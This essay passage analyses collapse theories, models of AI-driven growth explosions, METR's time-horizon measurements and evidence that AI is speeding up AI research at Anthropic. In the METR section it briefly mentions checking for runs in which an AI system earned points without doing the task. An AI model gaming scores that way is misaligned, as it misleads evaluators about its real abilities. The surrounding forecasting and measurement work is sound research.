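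In 2010 Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Unrest had been declining for decades, so he was predicting a reversal. Using data up to 2018, Turchin and Korotayev later found that riots and anti-government demonstrations had become about ten times as frequent in both the United States and Britain. Those data predate the protests and riots that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020.

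This is a better record than most theories of history have, but the test was lenient. Turchin and Korotayev were assessing Turchin's own forecast, and "growing instability" was vague enough for them to choose how to measure it. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, for which they had no full model. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, might explain the rise in all five countries, and the stress formula leaves out influences from abroad.

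Turchin also describes a shorter cycle of violence, with American peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970 and another due around 2020. There was no peak in 1820, which Turchin and Korotayev attribute to favourable conditions. Their explanation may be correct, but allowing such exceptions makes the theory harder to refute. Turchin set himself a stricter test in 2017 with *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, which forecast more than 100 violent events per five years in the United States, worse than the peak around 1970.

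Few other researchers have tried to prove the theory wrong. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found 35 works mainly about the theory, of which 16 apply it to a case and two set out to test it. One is the assessment by Turchin and Korotayev, and the other found conditions that limit how well the theory applies outside farming societies.

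Even if Turchin is right, he is forecasting crises rather than collapse. The cases in his literature include the English Civil War, the French Revolution and the American Civil War. Such crises typically last 10 to 15 years. These wars and revolutions killed enormous numbers of people but did not stop technology from advancing. Isaac Newton published his *Principia* 36 years after the fighting in England ended. A study of 168 historical crises, which Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos summarise, found that their consequences were largely uncorrelated and that there was no typical crisis. A high stress score would therefore give little idea of how bad a crisis might get.

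### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, argues that out-of-control oligarchy causes societies to break down, as Publishers Weekly summarises his view. In his account, early farmers came to rely on "lootable" resources such as grain, which an armed group could see, store and seize. Rulers used them to build unequal, extractive states, which he calls Goliaths. As the elite takes more, the society becomes less able to withstand war, drought or disease. Like Tainter, Kemp thinks ordinary people sometimes gain from a collapse. Kirkus Reviews reports that he considers Somalia, for example, better off without its dictatorship.

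Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, draws on a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years, which is broader evidence than Tainter's three main cases. States lasted 326 years on average, and the largest ones only 155. But Kemp admits that 99.99% of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from the historical record, according to Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026). States that exist today also have no final lifespan, so leaving them out can make states look shorter-lived than they are.

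The end of a state is also a poor measure of collapse. The Soviet Union ended in 1991 after 69 years, but its cities, engineers and nuclear weapons remained. Inequality is hard to test as a cause of collapse because nearly every large state in history has been very unequal, including those that lasted for centuries. A test would have to show that more unequal states fell sooner, after allowing for their size, neighbours and climate.

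### Would a collapse be permanent?

According to the publisher's summary of his book, Kemp thinks that a future collapse would probably be global, swift and irreversible, because modern systems are so fast and interconnected. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but whether anyone could recover from it is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. Civilisation might stay at a low level for centuries and still recover.

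Many societies have recovered from disaster. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years, but kingdoms, universities and crafts carried on. The Greeks lost writing when the Mycenaean palaces fell, then regained it by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. Western Europe got back many lost Greek texts from Byzantium and the Arabic-speaking world. The Maya never rebuilt most of their great southern cities, but millions of people speak Mayan languages today.

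Greece and western Europe had neighbours to learn from, but survivors of a global collapse would not. They would still know that germs cause disease and that electricity is possible, and thousands of libraries would hold printed instructions. Written instructions are not always enough, though. In the 2000s the United States struggled for years to make Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s, because it had kept few records of the process and most of the experts had left. Advanced chips would be far harder to make again, because they depend on thousands of specialised suppliers and on credit and contracts that people trust.

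Fuel would be a problem too. The well that started the American oil industry in 1859 was about 21 metres deep, and oil that easy to reach is mostly gone. But a great deal of coal remains, Brazil still smelts some of its iron with charcoal, and ruined cities would be full of steel and refined copper. A slower second industrial revolution seems more likely than none.

Simulations can't settle whether civilisation is heading for collapse. In one scenario of *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), civilisation goes through three cycles of collapse and recovery in 1,000 years if no more than 15% of its resources come back each time, but only one if 60% do. The model shows how resource recovery could affect the number of collapses, but the fraction recovered is an assumption.

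If millions of people survived in several regions, their descendants would probably rebuild, but this could easily take centuries, and the result might not resemble the present world.

### How likely is a collapse in any one year?

A collapse matters for the prospects of AI only if it is deep enough to halt advanced technology. Here, that means nobody anywhere can make advanced computer chips for at least a generation. The hazard rate is the chance that such a collapse happens in a given year if it has not happened already.

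None of the four theories supplies such a rate. Tainter has no measure of how close a society is to collapse, World3's own users say its dates are unreliable, and Turchin's theory is about unrest. Kemp's average lifespans come closest to a base rate. If the risk is the same every year, an average lifespan of 326 years implies a hazard of 0.31% a year, and 155 years implies 0.65%. But these are rates for the end of a single state. If one ending in thirty took the most advanced technology with it, the lower rate would drop to about 0.01% a year. One in thirty is a guess, and the true figure could be lower still, because a technology lost in one region can survive in others.

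Industrial civilisation has gone about 250 years without a collapse of this kind, which suggests an upper limit on the hazard of about 1.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting this far would have been only about 5%. This reasoning assumes that the past resembles the present, but nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. Counting only the years since then raises the upper limit to about 3.6% a year.

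Models of early societies do not narrow the range. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024) subjected simulated pre-industrial societies to random shocks. None collapsed when they used up nature slowly, while up to 90% collapsed within 1,000 years when they used it up fast. The annual risk of collapse therefore ranges from zero to about 0.2%, depending on the rate of depletion the modellers chose.

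A range of 0.01% to 1% a year is about as much as this evidence can support, and neither end is firm.

| Hazard per year | Chance within 25 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |

The middle row gives a convenient working figure, but no source here singles it out. Collapse is very unlikely even over a century at the bottom of the range, but at the top it is more likely than not within the lifetime of a child born today.

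## How could AI make growth explode, and what could hold it back?

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They found that population had grown faster than exponentially. Its growth rate had itself risen, roughly in proportion to the number of people:

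dN/dt = aN²

The solution is N = C/(T − t), where C is about 180 billion and T is the date at which the formula divides by zero. The best fit put T at 13 November 2026. The population in any year is about 180 billion divided by the number of years left until T, so each doubling takes half the remaining time. The economy in the earlier example, which reaches infinite output in year 50, grows in the same way.

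Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) made clear that von Foerster did not believe the human race would become infinite. He wanted people to bring the birth rate under control. But the formula matched population growth well for three decades. At the halfway point in 1994, population was slightly above the prediction, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* It then fell below the prediction and stayed there. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. For 2016, the formula gives more than 16 billion people, but the actual population was about 7.5 billion.

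In a poor farming society, the link from people to ideas in Jones's models would produce this equation. Better technology yields more food, which lets more children survive, so population rises in step with technology and grows at a rate proportional to its size. This feedback ended when richer parents began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s and has since dropped below 1%, even though technology kept improving.

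In the blog post *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019) argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers.

### Machines in the idea equation

In Chad Jones's equation for ideas, the growth rate of A, the stock of ideas, is α × N^λ × A^(−β). The Empty Planet follows when N, the number of people, keeps shrinking. If machines can do research, N can be the number of machines instead. A society can then spend its income on machine researchers whose ideas raise its income, without depending on births.

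Ben Jones and Chad Jones worked out the consequences with the French economist Philippe Aghion. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, began with an economy in which machines make all the goods. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and technology improves at a rate g, then, ignoring wear and tear,

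growth rate of output = g + sA

Suppose technology improves by 1% a year and sA starts at 2%, so that output grows by 3%. Technology doubles every 70 years, and sA doubles with it, so growth is 5% after 70 years, 9% after 140 and 17% after 210. The growth rate never stops rising, but income is finite at every date, which makes this a "type one" explosion.

Automating research has a stronger effect. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's version, people still make the goods but machines produce all the ideas, so the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to K × A^(−β), where K is the stock of machines and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. Better ideas raise output, more output pays for more machines, and more machines find ideas faster. The economists proved that if β is below 1, income in this model becomes infinite at a definite date, a "type two" explosion.

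That proviso matters because Chad Jones's estimates of β for the whole economy are 2 and 3. With values like those, automating research alone would not produce a singularity. Automating production as well would produce one, however hard ideas become to find. The stock of machines then grows at the rate sA, and dividing one growth equation by the other shows that A ends up roughly proportional to K^(λ/(1+β)). With λ = 1 and β = 3, the growth rate of K is proportional to the fourth root of K, so the economy needs sixteen times as many machines to double its growth rate. Even so, if the stock of machines starts out growing at 5% a year, the formula reaches infinity in about 80 years.

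Aghion and colleagues also found that a singularity can happen without complete automation if tasks can replace one another fairly easily. In one of their examples, machines do only half the tasks in factories and laboratories, and income still becomes infinite in finite time. The last step of the published proof was wrong, according to a margin note on Jones's copy, but the economist Philip Trammell has since supplied a correct one. The result depends on how easily tasks substitute for each other, and most economists who work on this think they are poor substitutes.

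### AI that improves its own software

Building factories and robots takes years. A quicker loop would run entirely in software, on computer chips that already exist. Let A now stand for how efficiently AI software uses a chip. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the number of researchers rises in proportion to A itself. Putting A in place of N gives

growth rate of A = α × A^(λ−β)

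If λ is greater than β, the larger research workforce that each improvement brings speeds up progress more than the loss of easy discoveries slows it. Growth then accelerates and, on paper, A becomes infinite after 1/((λ−β)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. If λ equals β, progress continues at a steady pace. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

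Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. An explosion needs r above 1. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of research effort. An r of 1.5 means that each 1% increase in effort came with a 1.5% improvement in software.

For the economy as a whole, Jones's figures of λ = 1 and β = 3 give an r of only a third. r seems to be higher for AI software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after machines had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

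In the simple equation, growth reaches ten times its starting rate when 90% of the time until growth becomes infinite has passed. Taken literally, a tenfold speed-up after eighteen months would therefore put the singularity only two months later. Chan and colleagues do not claim this. They treat acceleration as lasting only while r stays above 1, and they describe the uncertainty about r as substantial.

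The main dispute is over what produced the past improvements. AI companies hired more researchers, but they also bought far more chips, which researchers need to test their ideas. If the extra chips produced much of the improvement, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimates of r suggest. Companies have not published enough figures on how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems to settle the dispute.

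*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reduces the disagreement to how well research labour can substitute for computing power. A software explosion can go ahead with the chips available if better researchers can learn from small experiments what others would need big ones to learn, but not if every idea needs a large trial run. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-only explosion if experiments must keep growing in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but a method that works at small scale may fail at a larger one.

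The number of potential AI researchers is less of a problem. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems are as good as experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But chips that are running AI researchers can't also run experiments, and even a million researchers would have to wait three months or more for some training runs to finish. Data could also run short in fields such as biology, where AI systems find it much harder to check their own answers than in mathematics and programming.

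An r somewhat above 1 therefore makes a software explosion possible, but the evidence doesn't justify more confidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, wrote the paper with many others, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who know AI research first-hand but work for companies that are trying to automate it.

Even an explosion in software need not cause an explosion in income. Aghion and colleagues model cognitive and physical tasks separately and let machine intelligence go to infinity. If physical work is essential to production, the direct effect on output may be modest. For income to explode, AI would also have to find ways to make physical work far more productive.

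### Weak links

Suppose a job takes 50 hours, including one hour of writing software. If AI could write the software instantly, the job would take 49 hours, and the same worker could finish about 2% more jobs a year. Further improvements in AI's ability to write software would save no more time. Economists call the tasks that fill the other 49 hours weak links, because they are essential and limit total output however productive the other tasks become.

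How tightly weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. When ε is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for what happens if tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes:

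new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. At an elasticity of one half, infinitely good software would raise GDP by about 2%, the same gain as in the 50-hour job. The table applies the formula to larger shares of the economy.

| What becomes infinitely productive | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
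| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which infinitely productive cognitive work would make the country less than a fifth richer. One reason is that studies of how easily firms swap workers for machines almost always find values below 1. Another is that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to about 3% now, although there is vastly more computing power. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

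These are reasonable grounds for thinking that ε is below 1 today, but much weaker grounds for choosing a particular value in an economy where machines do nearly everything. The bottom row of the table shows how much that value matters. The software figure counts only the gains from infinitely good software in the jobs software does now, so it leaves out any new job that very cheap programming would make possible, including research.

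Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone with a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones still considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, although the American rate has stayed close to 2% a year for 150 years. He expects the large gains to come late, once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output.

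### How slow could the acceleration be?

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, tried to estimate when this might happen, starting by measuring past automation. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine when it becomes cheaper. Switching brings no immediate gain, because the costs are equal at that point, but gains follow because machines keep improving while people hardly do. For example, a university graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays than one in 1950.

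To estimate how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

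The economists rightly call their measurement "heroic". When they assume that ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are, and they call the whole paper preliminary.

To project the future, they add an equation for ideas in which research spending produces discoveries and discoveries improve machines. It uses the familiar values λ = 1 and β = 3. They then run the model with two rates of machine improvement.

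| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person | 2.0% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome if machines can eventually do every task | Explosion, more than 75 years away | Infinite income around 2060 |

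If AI follows past patterns, people in 2060 will be only 13% richer than if growth had stayed at its present rate. Whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever makes no visible difference for the next 75 years, but it determines growth in the very long run. If some tasks always need people, growth ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Their examples of work that people will probably still do for decades include sitting with a dementia patient through a confused night and rewiring an old building.

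Even in the computer-industry case, which is meant to be extreme, the singularity takes about 40 years to arrive. That case also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice as fast as the American economy has grown. If the rest of the economy began to behave like the computer industry only in 2030, the singularity would presumably come nearer to 2070.

Whether growth can explode in this model depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly ideas feed back into the production of more ideas. Above 1, growth explodes even if the population is constant. Below 1, growth settles at a rate proportional to population growth:

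long-run growth = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. Φ is about 2 in the computer-industry case and 0.95 in the other. Jones and Tonetti set n at 1% a year, which gives an eventual growth rate of 19%, although the economy takes centuries to get near it. With a constant population the same formula gives zero. In a world with falling birth rates, then, AI that merely continued past patterns would raise living standards for a long time without freeing growth from its dependence on the number of people.

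The value of 0.95 is too close to 1 to rely on. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for estimating Φ from the rate at which firms automate the remaining human tasks, which they put at 1.7% a year. A rate of 1.75% would give a Φ of exactly 1, and ChatGPT's judgements are far too imprecise to distinguish between the two rates. The forecast for the next few decades is more reliable, because when Φ is near 1, growth changes slowly whether Φ is above or below 1.

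Some economists expect even less in the short run. As Jones and Tonetti report, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points.

### Is AI just more of the same automation?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) briefly critiques an earlier draft of the Jones and Tonetti paper. Coey thinks the draft describes past automation well but doubts that it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different, since its building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago.

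Part of his complaint is about where research effort goes. In the model, one stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks, according to a fixed pattern. In a real economy, a task that holds up everything else becomes very expensive, and a company can make a fortune by automating it, so researchers would probably concentrate on such tasks. This would strengthen the weak links faster, though some of them are weak precisely because decades of well-paid effort have failed to automate them.

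Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, as a third way of doing a task alongside people and ordinary machines. The model already lets machines replace people completely at any task, so this addition changes less than it seems to. Digital workers would add speed, because a company can copy a program in minutes, while the model's machines accumulate at the pace of ordinary investment.

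His more fundamental objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI in particular. Its research equation has an r of a third, far too low for ideas alone to set off an explosion, while estimates for AI software are between 1.2 and 1.9. Much of the disagreement between economists who expect growth of 2.5% in 2075 and computer scientists who expect years of progress in weeks comes from this difference in r. Both values may be right, because they describe different things. A model with a separate stock of AI software could show explosive progress in that software while building and nursing kept improving at their old pace. Nobody has measured how quickly progress in AI software would speed up improvements in the rest of the economy.

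Chan and colleagues take a software explosion seriously, but they concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much. Experiments take time, new materials need new supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulation.

Coey also doubts that λ and β will stay the same, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work or avoid useless experiments. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons ideas may be getting harder to find. One is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and a machine that can absorb the whole literature would largely escape this problem. The other is that people have already made the easy discoveries. This would slow an AI down as well, because AI may help researchers search but would not change what is left to find.

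Coey's remaining suggestion is that people and machines often do a task together, so better machines might raise the productivity of the person at the bottleneck. A nurse with good diagnostic software, for example, might see more patients. Coey presents all of these ideas as possible extensions and grants that they are much easier to propose than to build. The objections show that Jones and Tonetti could be too cautious, but not by how much.

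Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes and say the truth is likely to be a mixture. But their evidence does not rule out AI being faster than the computer industry, which was the fastest part of the old economy.

### Limits that intelligence would not remove

Even if AI removed every weak link that depends on human labour, others would remain. The plainest ones Aghion and colleagues list are laws of nature. Computing speed has increased about a hundred billion times since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly, and Carnot's theorem limits how much more efficient they can become. If steam enters a turbine at 600°C and leaves at 25°C, no design can turn more than about 66% of the heat into electricity. The best coal-fired stations already convert nearly half.

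If an essential task has a ceiling like this, output has one too, however intelligent the machines are. The ceiling could be very high, since a society that cannot improve its steam turbines can build solar panels instead. But any finite ceiling rules out a type two explosion.

A lack of incentives could slow growth before physical limits do. A company funds research because it expects to profit from a new product until a better one replaces it. Aghion and colleagues consider a case in which machines do the early part of each innovation but people must finish it. If innovations followed each other almost instantly, none would stay profitable long enough to cover the cost of the human work, and growth would taper off. Governments or prizes could fund that work instead, so this barrier is weaker than Carnot's limit.

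Waste heat would become a problem within decades if energy use grew explosively. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If people used a hundred times as much, from nuclear power or fuels, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Energy use would reach that level in 48 years if it grew at 10% a year, and in 18 years at 30%. For the economy to keep growing after that without overheating the planet, people would have to get more value from each unit of energy, use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, or move industry into space.

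## What do measurements of AI progress imply about the date?

Jones and Tonetti's two cases give dates for a growth explosion that are decades apart, mainly because nobody knows how fast machines will take over the work that people still do. Another approach is to test AI systems directly and measure how quickly they improve. The best-known tests come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

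### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current test, which has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates. An AI system then attempts every task six times, and staff check for runs in which it earned points without doing the task.

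METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points make k about 0.58, so the model should succeed at about 72% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. The same curve puts the model's 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that figure mostly shows that the curve is unreliable at very high success rates. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons.

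A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can vary widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

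### How fast the horizon is growing

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values are METR's estimates from January 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May and had added nothing newer by September.

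*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR added that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the measurement with more tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024.

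The gap between seven months and 89 days comes mostly from which years are counted, but partly from the choice of tasks. With the larger set of tasks, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Four months is a reasonable middle value, but the true figure could be as high as seven months or as low as 89 days.

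METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks in its original set took people between one second and 16 hours. Once a system can do most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond nearly all the data, so a few successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. A better reading would need many tasks that each take a skilled person several days or weeks, and METR would have to pay people to do them.

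### From 16 hours to a working month

It takes 3.4 doublings to get from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours, and about seven to get to a working year of 2,000 hours. The table counts from spring 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (early 2027) | 20 months (end of 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (mid-2027) | 28 months (summer 2028) |
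| 7 months | 24 months (spring 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |

If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was well above 16 hours, all these dates are too late. The dates also assume that the trend continues at task lengths where nobody has tested it.

These dates are for 50% success, and higher reliability takes longer. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was nearly 11 times the 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates. If they double every four months, a system would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in the second half of 2028, about 14 months after reaching 50%.

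Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose checking a month-long programming job takes 20 hours. A system that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so a person spends 40 hours checking instead of 167 hours programming. That works well for software with thorough automatic tests, but a 50% success rate is far too low for bridge design, where a mistake may stay hidden until the bridge is carrying traffic.

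METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The human times also come from people who don't know the project. METR compares them to the times of a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who had worked on the same code for years might need far fewer than 16 hours.

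METR expects the horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude, but it has found similar exponential growth in other fields. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter and grows at the same rate is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at the four-month pace. This may be a fair guess for office work, but we can learn little from it about nursing or construction, the sort of weak links that matter most in Jones and Tonetti's model.

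Even a system that could do a month of almost anyone's desk work would not be transformative until people used it widely. American factories took about four decades after the first power stations opened to switch most of their machinery to electricity, partly because they had to rearrange whole buildings to benefit from it. Software spreads faster, but companies would still have to reorganise their work and decide who is liable for mistakes.

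### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The table keeps each doubling time fixed. Doubling times would shorten if AI systems sped up the research that improves them, which is the software loop that Chan and colleagues examined. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this, which the company crosses when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research and AI is plausibly the reason. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Anthropic then gave METR's researchers 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff.

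METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, found that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

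The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models account for part of the difference, and an earlier estimate that left out the newest ones was 1.7.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to AI, but is very uncertain about that figure. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

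Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers go faster. METR's independence is some reason to trust its conclusion, since it takes no payment for such work and contradicted what Anthropic had published. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a story of rapid progress.

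The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best objection to the public evidence. As 80,000 Hours reports, he points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he gets a speed-up by a factor of only 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied more on the redacted evidence than on the scores. That may be true, but anyone who can't see that evidence has to trust METR. A factor between 1.4 and 2 seems the fairest reading of the public evidence.

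There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic's gains look smaller when measured against rival companies' models, so it may have been partly catching up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The index can also miss real gains. Its mathematics scores are rising only slightly faster than before, although AI systems have started solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

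METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Using Anthropic's private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between that figure and the threshold of 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold.

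The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher able to advance deep learning by March 2028, and that the company says it is making strong progress.

### How much faster are the researchers?

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff say that their best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower on their own projects, yet the programmers afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but people's reports of their own productivity are still unreliable.

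Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based his estimate on the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if each line was as useful as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about usefulness is questionable, since AI can write long programs where short ones would do.

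In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on its assessment, calculates how much faster software must improve to produce the doubled pace. She models capability as the product of computing power and software efficiency. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software must improve three times as fast as usual for total growth to double. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

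If researchers and the chips for their experiments contribute equally to software research, and the number of chips keeps growing as before, research output rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling output therefore takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her guess to about 10 times.

She notes that 10 is close to the 12 that staff report. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR puts little weight on the staff's figure, and hers depends heavily on the inputs. If the true speed-up is Ord's 1.4 and software accounts for half of the growth, software is improving 1.8 times as fast, which takes only 3.2 times the labour before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. AI would then be helping researchers a lot, but far less than a tenfold increase in labour would.

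The calculation also shows why a large gain for researchers can speed up progress only modestly. In this model, labour would have to rise much more steeply than it has so far for the pace to double again.

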